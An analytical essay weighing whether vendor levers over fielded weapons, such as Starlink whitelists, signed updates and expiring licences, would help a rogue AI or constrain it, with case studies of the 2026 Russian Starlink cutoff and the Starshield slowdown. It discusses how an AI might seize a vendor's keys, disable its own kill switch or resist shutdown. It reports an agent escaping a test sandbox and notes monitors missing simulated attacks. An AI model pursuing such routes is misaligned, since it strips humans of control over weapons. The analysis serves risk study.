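# Would vendor control over fielded weapons help a rogue AI or constrain one?

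## The two readings and the controls they concern

Armies still depend on their suppliers long after equipment arrives. A drone may need its maker's satellite network to fly, a jet may need its maker's spare parts, and a planning system may need its maker's maps. The vendor, the company that makes a weapon, network or piece of infrastructure, therefore keeps some control over fielded weapons. Fielded weapons are those already in the hands of troops, along with the equipment they need to work. A lever is any means by which a vendor can degrade or stop delivered equipment.

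A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people responsible for it. If one ever came into conflict with human armies, would vendor control help it or hold it back?

On the chokepoint reading, vendor control helps a rogue AI because seizing one company would disable many forces. For example, an army might control its drones through one company's satellite network, which serves only devices on a whitelist. If an AI took over the company's systems and deleted the army's terminals from the whitelist, pilots could not reach their drones and headquarters could not reach the front.

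Suppose instead that humans keep control of the company and the AI takes the drones. The company's engineers can then cut the AI off from the drones by deleting their terminals from the list, the same edit the AI would make if it controlled the company. On the off-switch reading, vendor control constrains a rogue AI because humans could disable weapons it controls.

### How a vendor keeps control after delivery

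Besides using the whitelist, a vendor can deny a connection by declining to switch it on. Ukrainian forces once prepared a naval drone strike on Russia's Black Sea Fleet off occupied Crimea. The operation needed Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Lunić recounts in *Who Holds the Switch?* (2026) that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, declined to activate it on the ground that the strike risked too much escalation.

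Software updates give the vendor another means of control. Much modern equipment accepts only updates that carry the vendor's cryptographic signature. The vendor makes the signature with a secret key, and the equipment checks it with a matching public key and rejects any update that fails. This keeps out forgeries, but it also lets whoever has the secret key remove functions with an update, or refuse to sign one that troops badly need. For example, the security researcher Bruce Schneier described in his essay *Lock-In* how an Apple update of September 2007 erased unauthorised software from iPhones and left some unlocked ones unusable.

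Equipment that runs on an expiring licence or credential stops working if the vendor does not renew it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If licences last thirty days and renewal dates are spread evenly across the month, a vendor that stops renewing them disables a third of the equipment within ten days and all of it within thirty. With one-day licences, whoever controlled the renewals could disable all of it within a day. Expiry would also make it harder to remove an AI from a vendor's systems, because shutting down the vendor's servers would stop the renewals and eventually disable the equipment.

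Users can lose access to data while the hardware still works. DW (2025) reported that the American satellite company Maxar disabled Ukraine's access to its satellite imagery in March 2025.

Withholding parts takes effect more slowly than cutting a drone's link, which leaves the pilot no time to adapt. King's College London's *Will the arms embargoes clip the wings of Russian air power* reviews embargoes on Rhodesia, South Africa and post-revolutionary Iran, among others, and finds that air forces gain time in similar ways, by stockpiling spares before the embargo, stripping some aircraft to keep others flying and looking for parts elsewhere.

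In the strict sense, a kill switch is a mechanism built to stop equipment at once by remote command. In 2008, for example, OnStar, a remote service for cars, planned a feature that would let police shut off a car's engine from a distance. Arms sellers use the term much more broadly. Fire Point's *Most Western weaponry comes with a hidden catch* (2026) applies it to any critical dependency, from encryption keys to interceptors that a supplier holds back. Fire Point is a Ukrainian arms maker that advertises its own products as free of vendor control, so it benefits from the broad definition. The narrow definition is more useful because it separates a switch that somebody has to build in, as the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has proposed for weapons, from a need for updates or spares, which arises whether or not anybody planned to exploit it.

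The OnStar example comes from Schneier (2008), *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, an early warning about remote control of devices in general. His main target was a Microsoft patent application for gadgets that would obey broadcast orders, so that phones would fall silent in restaurants and cameras would stop working in locker rooms. Schneier argued that giving one device authority over another requires a nearly flawless hierarchy of authority. He asked who would get the authority, what would stop them from abusing it, whether the owner could override an order, and whether someone else could override the override. He also asked what would happen when the controlling devices fell into the wrong hands, which he thought was inevitable. Most of the chokepoint reading is this last worry applied to a rogue AI. Schneier also mentioned that the Pentagon wanted a kill switch on aircraft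 and feared that enemies would install kill switches on their own equipment.

He made an exception for closed and specialised systems such as military hardware, where he wrote that remote control was comparatively easy to get right. The exception covers less than it used to, because armies now use commercial networks in combat. Starlink, for example, is hardly closed, since it has had terminals on both sides of the front line in Ukraine. Ukraine's military acquired hundreds of thousands of them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Russian troops used others that had come in through third countries under the names of front men.

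### Who holds the lever

A control can belong to the company, to the government that exports the equipment or to the army that uses it. The refusal to activate Starlink over Crimea was a company decision, and Lunić notes that no government could force immediate activation. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's upper house of parliament, made the complaint more generally in a debate, saying that control of Starlink "rests solely with Musk" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

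Maxar disabled the accounts but said that the US government had decided on the suspension. It referred further questions to a US intelligence agency.

An army could in principle also control its weapons without a vendor, using rules built into the weapons. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a proposal for safety rules in autonomous weapons, includes one rule that neutralises a weapon's armament if non-combatants capture it and another that destroys the weapon if hostile forces capture it.

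The parties often overlap. Starshield is SpaceX's satellite service for governments and militaries, built on Starlink's technology. The Pentagon funds it, SpaceX operates it and Ukraine's forces use it, so all three had a stake in control over the service when it ran below full capacity that October, as PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026) reported.

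For a rogue AI, the important distinction is between the right to use a control and the technical means to use it. In Maxar's case, Washington made the decision and the company had the means. An AI that took over a company would gain the means and have no obvious reason to respect a contract. Legal limits on the vendor would then offer no protection, though a technical limit might, such as a second key that only the army holds. Humans trying to switch off a captured weapon would be at a disadvantage in one respect, because they would need someone willing to authorise the shutdown as well as the means to do it.

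### The chokepoint reading, premise by premise

The chokepoint reading needs four things to be true at once.

1. The AI gains the vendor's authority, meaning the accounts, keys or obedient staff that make equipment accept a command.
2. The lever reaches many units.
3. The lever acts faster than users can replace what they lose.
4. Humans cannot quickly take the lever back.

The argument needs all four premises, so it is at most as probable as the weakest one. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. They are probably not independent, since an AI capable of seizing a vendor is more likely to be capable of keeping control of it, so the chance could be much higher. The 70% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these probabilities.

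There is now some evidence that an AI could break into a company without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its agents had escaped confinement during a security test and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). But breaking into a vendor would not by itself give an AI the vendor's control over weapons. A careful arms maker can keep its signing keys on machines with no internet connection, so an intruder in the office network would not have them.

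The closest published argument about reach is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which concerns human plotters. It considers a future in which AI from a single project has designed most of a country's autonomous weapons. Those weapons might share weaknesses, and an attacker who found a few could disable some systems and seize others. The attacker would not need all of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent providers. Applying this argument to a rogue AI is an inference, and Forethought says that today's systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. The chokepoint reading requires far less automation than Forethought's scenario, though, because it only requires disabling weapons, and a cut connection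 stops a drone with a human pilot just as well as one without.

Lunić's concept of "switch power" bears on replacement. A provider has this power when its infrastructure is operationally central, no comparable substitute exists, none could arrive in time, and the provider keeps real discretion over access or terms. Lunić writes that SpaceX reportedly raised its prices for military satellite services during US operations against Iran, and that the Pentagon paid because replacing the service mid-campaign was unrealistic. Militaries with less money than the Pentagon would presumably find it even harder to switch suppliers in time. Of the four conditions, a rogue AI could do without only discretion, because a vendor contractually bound to provide a service may still be technically able to stop it.

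If a rogue AI seized a vendor's controls, humans might be able to take them back. Axios points out that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop it. A vendor is easier to find because it has offices, ground stations and staff, and police or soldiers can enter its buildings. But retaking the buildings would not undo the theft of a signing key. Equipment in the field would keep accepting the stolen key until it received a replacement, which is usually delivered in an update signed with the old key.

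### The off-switch reading, premise by premise

The off-switch reading has four premises of its own.

1. Humans still hold the vendor.
2. The captured weapons still need the vendor.
3. The AI cannot remove that need.
4. Humans notice and act in time.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that even if humans lose control of autonomous weapons, the machines still depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance and can do only limited damage before these run out. This is a dependence on supplies in general, not on the vendor in particular. Fuel, for example, comes from many sellers, and an AI that could buy or steal it would not need permission from the company that built the weapon.

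Whether the AI could remove the need is more contested. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports the view that one of a superintelligent AI's first subgoals would be to disable its own kill switch, since being switched off would stop it from achieving its other goals. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons may resist shutdown commands. Both points weaken the case for controls that require the weapon to receive and carry out an order. They have less force against controls that withdraw a service the weapon uses. Software that ignores a shutdown order still loses its satellite link if the provider cuts off service, and the AI would have to find another link or fly the weapon without one.

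This reading may be weakest in relying on humans to notice in time. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and many thought existing capabilities were insufficient. The exercise records only what people say they would do, and its agents had already spread across many systems, which is harder to deal with than one captured fleet. But the response to a captured fleet could also be delayed, because nobody is likely to order a vendor to cut off an army's drones while the army is still arguing about who is flying them.

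Evidence on how well AI companies monitor their own systems is mixed. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In its risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, another AI developer, describes testing its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor missed half the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 in all ten. Neither result concerns weapons. Detection must also be followed by a response, and Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

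### Where the readings meet

Both readings assume that troops depend on the vendor. If they can replace a lost link in an afternoon, the chokepoint reading fails, and very likely the off-switch reading does too, because an AI with the same equipment could probably also replace it. An American engineer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians* described this dependence in a war between humans. After a cutoff hit Russian units, he warned that Musk could "just as easily" switch off Ukraine's command and control. Armies are trying to reduce this dependence. By December 2026, Ukraine was finding workarounds for Starlink and its NATO allies wanted systems of their own (Tucker and Lawrence, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, 2026). Each workaround makes control of the vendor less useful to a rogue AI, but also makes the vendor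 less reliable as a way to stop one.

So what a lever does depends on what the AI already holds.

| | AI does not hold the weapons | AI holds the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does not hold the vendor** | Humans use the lever on one another, as they do now. | Humans can stop the captured weapons, if the AI still needs the vendor. |
| **AI holds the vendor** | The AI can stop human forces that depend on the vendor. | The AI can keep its own weapons running and stop the rest. Humans must retake the vendor or cut other supplies. |

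An AI that held both the vendor and the weapons would be in the position of Forethought's human plotters, who disable some forces and use the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that favours an off switch for dangerous AI development, raises the related questions of which authorities should control that switch and how to harden it so that a misaligned AI could not use it to shut off other AI activities. An AI might also hold only part of the vendor or the weapons, such as the vendor's customer database but not its signing key, or a hundred drones out of ten thousand.

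No known cutoff of fielded weapons has involved a rogue AI. Companies, governments and human attackers carried out all of them, so any lesson about AI has to be inferred from what people did. These cases can show how much a control disrupts the use of a weapon and how users cope, but they provide much less evidence about whether an AI could take over such a control.

### What to measure in a cutoff

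Reach is the number of units that lose something and the share of the force they make up. Speed is the time between the decision to use a control and its effect. A fast control helps whoever acts first, which in a surprise takeover would be the AI.

Selectivity is how well a cutoff stops service to the intended users while sparing the rest. The off-switch reading depends heavily on it, because if the network can't distinguish captured drones from those still under human control, humans can stop the captured ones only by grounding their own. An AI attacking every customer at once would have little need for selectivity. Duration is the time from the loss of service until it returns or users find a substitute. A two-day cutoff during an offensive may do more harm than a two-month cutoff in a quiet winter.

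A rogue AI's actions could also be harder to attribute. Maxar's customers knew within days who was responsible because the company named the US government in a statement. An AI inside a vendor could send commands through the ordinary channel with valid credentials, and for some time the result might look like a fault, a billing dispute or a political decision.

The last measure is who could reverse the cutoff. DW reported the Maxar suspension on 7 March 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reports that users were regaining access by 12 March, a day after talks between Washington and Kyiv lifted the restrictions on military aid. Ukraine could negotiate because the decision lay with a government that wanted something from it, and the company was ready to turn the accounts back on.

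## Russia's army loses Starlink, February 2026

In early February 2026, SpaceX cut off the Russian army's smuggled Starlink terminals at Ukraine's request. This is the closest real case to the off-switch reading, because a hostile force depended on a vendor, its opponents persuaded the vendor to act, and the equipment stopped working. Unlike Ukraine, which had been able to bargain for its Maxar images, Russia had little to bargain with because its army had never been a lawful customer.

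### Two years of smuggled terminals

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops used smuggled terminals because they had nothing comparable of their own. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes a Russian digital command network that still does not fully work after decades of development and a satellite system too slow for anything but short text messages.

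*What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) reports that one of the first documented Russian Starlink terminals turned up in the Serebryansky forest in January 2024. That year a shop in the occupied city of Kreminna began selling them to soldiers. Ukraine urged SpaceX to block Russian access, and in the spring Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, promised to restrict it as far as possible. Russian use kept growing anyway. By late 2025 a Ukrainian reconnaissance operator saw terminals at almost every Russian position along the front. When his unit destroyed one, the Russians replaced it by the next morning.

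Some of the supply may have begun as aid to Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Nearly half of USAID Starlink terminals sent to Ukraine* reports that a US inspector general traced almost half of the terminals supplied through USAID to Russian-occupied areas. The Ukrainian service that distributed the terminals had not tracked them, so little was known about who had them. Their location does not prove that soldiers were using them.

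Russian officers used the connection to watch live drone video at their command posts and direct pilots and artillery. They also used it to steer inexperienced infantry. Assault troops carried a camera and a terminal so that a distant commander could see what they saw and guide them one kilometre at a time, as CEPA's *Sound of Silence* describes. (CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, is an American think tank.)

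In late 2025 Russian units began mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones. A satellite link is hard to jam and lets a pilot steer a drone far beyond ordinary radio range. One drone reportedly flew more than 230 kilometres in December, according to CEPA's *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications*. On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Around the same time another flew through Kyiv's government district, so low that officials on the seventh floor of the cabinet building looked down on it. *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* (Shuster, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials appealed directly to Musk soon afterwards.

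### How SpaceX told the two armies apart

SpaceX could not simply switch off Starlink over Ukraine, because the Ukrainian army used it as its main tool for communication and command, according to The Insider's *No connection*. A blanket cutoff would probably have hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

Cutting off only the occupied areas would also have been difficult. Russian and Ukrainian positions often intermingle in a wide grey zone, and Ukrainian troops would have lost their own connection as they advanced. Users can also fake a terminal's location. A general in Ukraine's SBU intelligence service told Shuster that by early 2023 his people had hacked the terminals' positioning system so that Musk could not shut the terminals off at will.

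Customer records did not help much either. Only half of the terminals in Ukraine had come through official channels, so an account with an odd foreign owner could presumably belong to a Ukrainian unit.

SpaceX's first measure applied to every terminal, whoever owned it. By 31 January the company was blocking any terminal that moved faster than about 90 km/h. (Reports of the threshold range from 70 to 90.) TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* notes that this is just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using. The limit therefore cut off those drones but not terminals in trenches. It also affected Ukraine's drones. Shuster, who had arranged to join a Ukrainian drone unit that week, learned from its commander that the links were failing above 80 km/h. The unit had to keep its drones on the ground.

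Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced the second measure, the whitelist, on 2 February. Ukraine listed its own terminals and SpaceX refused service to the rest, so Ukraine no longer had to find the Russian ones. Army communications officers entered each terminal's identifying numbers in DELTA, the military's battlefield management system. Businesses applied through a state website, and civilians took a passport and tax number to a public service centre, according to the ministry's instructions in *Starlink registration*. Enforcement began on 4 February according to Naber, or 5 February according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

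The cutoff distinguished Russian from Ukrainian terminals well but not perfectly. Some Ukrainian military terminals lost service because nobody had registered them yet, and at first SpaceX and the ministry updated the list only once a day. OSW cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser responsible for the issue, as saying that most Ukrainian users had registered in time and had no serious problems from the cutoff. He was judging his own project, but there are no reports of widespread Ukrainian outages. Within a few days, the Ukrainian terminals approved for use on drones were working in flight again.

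### What changed at the front

The cutoff almost certainly achieved its immediate aim of denying Starlink to Russian troops. Data from the internet company Cloudflare showed a drop in Starlink activity. Ukrainian eavesdroppers played Naber dozens of intercepted Russian transmissions, including one from a soldier who said his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left.

The best evidence of military harm comes from soldiers' accounts. A Ukrainian operator told Naber that Russian artillery fire, mortar fire and drone attacks all fell sharply on the day of the shutdown. *Ukraine Is Suddenly on the Offensive, With Help From Elon Musk* (Nikolaienko, Lovett and Matviichuk, Wall Street Journal, 20 March 2026) describes an incident that February that may help explain the drop. Russian forces spotted Ukrainian soldiers in a house and quickly hit it with two drones. Previously, more drones would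 have followed at once, but this time the commanders could not pass the position to other pilots quickly enough, and the Ukrainians got away.

Russia's defence ministry denied that the shutdown had affected its drone troops. Pro-war Russian bloggers ridiculed the denial, though many were also using the episode to attack the ministry.

Counts of Russian attacks are much less convincing. The Insider reports that Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, which is a fall of at least 40%. It also gives an average of around 180 a day for January and February, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was fairly ordinary. The fall also began two days before SpaceX enforced the whitelist. These figures are compatible with the loss of Starlink having no effect on the number of attacks, although Russian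 troops may have attacked as often as before and achieved less.

Estimates of the territory Ukraine retook vary because sources disagree about who had held it. The Insider's figures for less than a week of fighting run from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres. AFP's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026) reported 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, using data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. Only 72 of those were in areas that Kyiv and military analysts considered Russian-controlled, and the other 129 were in areas that Moscow claimed. One Ukrainian soldier told Gwara Media (2026) that his side had freed some of the supposedly liberated villages two months earlier.

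By late February Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of Ukraine's armed forces, claimed that his troops had taken 400 square kilometres since the end of January. In May the US Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve gave about the same total in *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress that draws heavily on the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Americans may have confirmed Syrskyi's figure or only adopted it. Even 400 square kilometres is less than 0.1% of Ukraine, and an analyst told Nikolaienko and colleagues that most of it was open fields and small villages.

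The DIA and the US military's European Command concluded that the cutoff had left Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded". But in the same report the DIA judged that Russia almost certainly still had a more effective command system than Ukraine, and that Russia held the advantage in most other respects.

### How much of this was Starlink?

Russia's own government was disrupting its army's communications at the same time. On 10 February the state internet censor began slowing down Telegram, the messaging app that many units used to share coordinates and drone video. The five days of Ukrainian gains reported by AFP began the next day, so their timing doesn't show how much each disruption contributed. The effects also overlapped, because many soldiers reached Telegram through Starlink and lost both at once. According to Kolomychenko, the authorities later agreed to postpone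 the slowdown in the war zone.

Before the cutoff, Ukraine had also prepared to attack. Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that Ukraine concentrated some of its best-equipped assault units in the southeast late in 2025. Nikolaienko and colleagues write that the counteroffensive there was already under way when Russia lost Starlink. A similar operation in the Kharkiv region reversed significant Russian gains the previous autumn, according to Hvylya's *FT revealed how the Starlink blackout helped Ukraine reclaim southern territory*. Russian troops still had Starlink then, so Ukraine could evidently take ground without a cutoff.

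Russia's advance was slowing too. It peaked at around 600 square kilometres in November 2025, or about 140 a week, according to ISW figures reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026). The Ukrainian mapping project DeepState put the weekly gain at 90 square kilometres by the end of January, then at 53, 28 and 21 in the first three weeks of February, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow’s territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia’s invasion* (2026). The two groups count differently, but part of the decline clearly came before the cutoff.

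Losing Starlink did not stop the Russian army from advancing in several places. OSW reported that in the first days after the cutoff, Russian forces gained ground southeast of Sloviansk, in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk. A Ukrainian soldier on the Vovchansk front told CEPA that nothing much had changed there.

Most plausibly, the cutoff made a prepared attack go considerably better in one sector but would have won Ukraine little territory by itself. Yan Matveyev, a Russian military analyst living abroad, expected roughly this at the time. According to RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback*, he said Ukraine would still need large forces to break through and might not have them.

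Russia's loss of Starlink suggests that, in a conflict with a rogue AI, cutting a link would create an opportunity that might last only weeks. Humans would need forces ready to use it.

### How Russian units coped

Ukraine had announced the whitelist before it took effect, but troops in the Zaporizhzhia region told Nikolaienko and colleagues that the Russians were completely unprepared. Russian commanders spent the first week assuring their men that the connection would soon return. The soldiers kept rebooting their terminals, which helped Ukrainian forces locate and hit them.

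The quickest fix was to get back onto the network by fraud. Russian units paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names, and one Russian drone channel reported 200 successful registrations. The SBU arrested a couple in the Odesa region who had allegedly agreed to do it for $30. Ukraine's headquarters for prisoners of war said Russians were also threatening prisoners' families to make them register terminals.

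A Ukrainian hacker group, the 256th Cyber Assault Division, exploited this demand by setting up a fake registration service. Russian soldiers who used it paid to submit their terminals' details and locations. The group said that in a week it had collected data on 2,420 terminals, almost $6,000, and the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to act as fronts. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation, according to The Insider, though Shuster notes that nobody could verify the numbers independently.

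Even a successful registration might not last. In The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?*, Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak pointed out that SpaceX could see a registered terminal operating on the Russian side of the front. That assumes the terminal's reported location is genuine, and the SBU's earlier hack suggests that a capable user could fake it.

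Other Russian units did without Starlink and returned to radios, which Ukrainians could intercept. One signals specialist told Nikolaienko and colleagues that his unit sometimes heard Russian movement orders a day ahead. The Russians also ran telephone and fibre-optic cable between positions and built chains of Wi-Fi relays, which needed antennas in high places. Sedlák (2026), in *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia’s communications problems*, reports that large antennas on the roofs of tall buildings were visible for many kilometres and quickly became targets.

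Russia also had its own satellites, and Beskrestnov said on 9 February that it had begun sending large numbers of terminals for them to the front. These satellites are geostationary, meaning they stay above one point on the equator, much higher than Starlink's, so the signal takes longer to arrive and the dish has to point precisely. Soldiers complained that wind or snow knocked the dish out of alignment, that setting it up required a code they could only look up online, and that its size gave their position away. A Ukrainian expert told The Insider that the dishes often revealed where company and battalion command posts were.

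In February, Ukrainians estimated that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command. In early March, Stupak expected Russia to need about three months, possibly longer, to roll out a technical solution on a large scale. The often-repeated 60% figure comes from the Wall Street Journal article of 20 March, where Ukrainian troops estimated that the Russians had regained about 60% of their earlier level of coordination. Nikolaienko and colleagues do not say how the troops made this estimate, so it is best read as an informed impression.

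The DIA later judged that Russian forces had largely restored their command and control by the end of June, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's report for April to June 2026. That was just under five months after the cutoff, reasonably close to both forecasts. In the meantime, the disruption had helped Ukraine mount more small counteroffensives.

Russia did not need a replacement as good as Starlink to restore command. Sedlák thinks such a replacement could take Russia several years, but Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in May that Russia might have its own satellite network across much of the front within a year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Recaptures 400 Sq Km of Territory*.

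### What it means for switching off an AI's weapons

The cutoff was most effective against drones that pilots steered through Starlink. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, had regularly posted videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines, but The Insider found none in the period it examined after the start of February. The lack of videos doesn't prove that the strikes stopped, but Ukrainian troops also reported that the Molniya drones that had been hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. Ground robots that relied on Starlink also became much less useful.

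Drones that did not use Starlink kept flying. Some had autonomous guidance and needed no link. Others trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, and Russian troops near Vovchansk used more of these after the cutoff. Still others use ordinary radio, with relay towers in Belarus extending the range. Russia had also fitted some long-range Shahed drones with modems that pass signals from one drone to the next, which Beskrestnov said allowed control from up to 600 kilometres away.

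This last group matters most for a rogue AI. Starlink was valuable to Russia largely because it connected weapons to distant decision-makers. An AI steering drones from a data centre would need the same kind of connection, and a cutoff could stop it in the same way. An AI running on the drones themselves might lose coordination and fresh intelligence but still be able to attack. Vendor control is therefore a weaker off switch the more a weapon can do alone.

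A whitelist would also work less well against captured weapons than it did against smuggled terminals. The Russian terminals were never on the list, so SpaceX could exclude them without identifying them. Drones that an AI had taken from an army would already be on the list, so humans would have to work out which ones they had lost and remove them. An AI with access to the army's registration system might be able to put them back.

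Russia's experience with registration fraud is somewhat encouraging. A rogue AI could also pay or threaten people to register equipment for it, but each time it would risk dealing with someone working for the other side. The fake registration service fooled Russians because they badly wanted to reconnect. An AI might be harder to fool, but it would also have to choose between staying offline and taking that risk.

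The least encouraging part is that SpaceX took at least two years to stop the hostile use. Russian forces were using Starlink by January 2024, Ukraine complained within months, and SpaceX did not cut them off until February 2026. A person familiar with the work told Shuster that SpaceX had created the whitelist software in about a day, so technology doesn't explain the delay. The same person called the shutdown a political decision by Musk and said that even people inside the company were unsure of his motives. Ukraine could not count on his continued help either. CBS News reported that Ukraine went more than a week without full use of Starlink that October.

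The restrictions came quickly once there was enough alarm. Beskrestnov publicly raised the possibility of Starlink on Shahed drones on 25 January, the speed limit was in force six days later, and the whitelist followed within another five days. By then the drones had hit a train and flown past the windows of the Ukrainian cabinet. An AI that used captured equipment less conspicuously might have much longer before anyone cut it off.

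## Ukraine's drones lose their Starshield links, October to December 2026

In October 2026, eight months after SpaceX cut off Russia's smuggled terminals, Ukrainian drones using Starshield lost their satellite links when they flew above a certain speed. The same thing happened in November. Ukraine got no warning, although it was a legitimate user with American backing.

This fits the chokepoint reading on a small scale, because Ukraine had built weapons around one vendor's network and could not quickly replace it. But the limit mainly affected fast drones and aircraft, and most of the army stayed online.

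### Ten days in October

Military terminals on fast-moving platforms began losing their connection during the night of 13 to 14 October, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Later on 14 October, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, wrote on Telegram that Starshield now worked only up to 100 miles per hour (about 160 km/h). The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported that day that he said nobody had warned Ukraine's forces and the limit had disrupted a number of missions.

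The cap alone would not explain how bad the first day was. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how terminals stopped working on fast-moving objects but by 15 October worked in motion again at up to 160 km/h. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (2026), Beskrestnov told the Associated Press that SpaceX had fixed outages that followed the restriction but had kept the cap. If he is right, Ukrainian pilots faced a deliberate change and an accidental fault at the same time.

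President Trump then said for several days that the service was fully back. A former defence ministry adviser quoted in NV's *Starlink and Starshield remain unstable in Ukraine despite Trump’s claim* (2026) said it was still unstable on 23 October. The next day, after a cap that had lasted ten days, Ukraine's defence ministry recorded stable connections at more than 400 km/h, according to *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026).

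### What the drones lost

The clearest damage was to air defence. Ukraine shoots down many of Russia's Shahed attack drones with interceptor drones, and an interceptor held to 161 km/h cannot reach the speed it needs, according to NV's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026). Russia's jet-powered Geran-5, which can fly at up to 600 km/h, is even harder to intercept (Katola, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, 2026). A slow interceptor could presumably still meet a fast target head-on, but it would get only one attempt. When the speed cap returned in November, Beskrestnov said it was also disrupting communication with the helicopters that track Shaheds.

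Some of Ukraine's medium-range strike drones also fly faster than the cap allows. During the November restrictions, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told Altman (2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*) that crews had to fly these drones more slowly and that the Russians were intercepting more of them. One Ukrainian formation uses satellite-linked drones against targets up to 150 miles (about 240 km) away. A drone that could cover that distance in an hour would need an hour and a half at 160 km/h, giving Russian air defences 50% longer to find it.

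Ravid adds that the October restrictions interfered with drones carrying supplies to soldiers at the front. ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026) says commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, though none of these reports gives a count. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the cap had left some offensive and interceptor drones "virtually useless", as quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026).

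### Who slowed the service?

The US and Ukraine were already arguing over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries when the cap appeared. Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices ahead of the November midterm elections. On 9 October, in Miami, his envoys told Ukrainian officials that the US was frustrated with the strikes. American officials also threatened to stop providing intelligence on Russian missile launches, according to The Straits Times. Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation by Trump and Musk.

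On 15 October Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit on its speed or use was up to the military or the president. Two American officials and a Western official partly supported this. They told Reuters that Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slower, and that the order came from inside the White House. They did not say who had given the order or who was responsible for carrying it out. One of the Ukrainian officials who called Washington for an explanation said they were told it was a White House decision.

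A senior US official responded that "no such request was ever made by the president", which leaves open whether someone else in the White House made it. The White House also called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua.

Suspicion moved to Musk on 20 October, when The Wall Street Journal reported that he had ordered the slowdown and discussed it with Trump before and after. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* makes the same claim about Musk, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the Journal's account. Trump denied speaking to Musk. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the US had nothing to do with Starlink's decisions, but Vice President JD Vance hinted that the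 White House had coordinated with Musk, according to ABC News.

Musk gave a different explanation on 24 October, the day full speed returned. He wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of Starlink, the civilian service, by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this loophole the week before. "We simply enforced our terms," he wrote (quoted in Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine’s satellite links on Saturday morning*). He still maintained that the government controlled any changes to Starshield.

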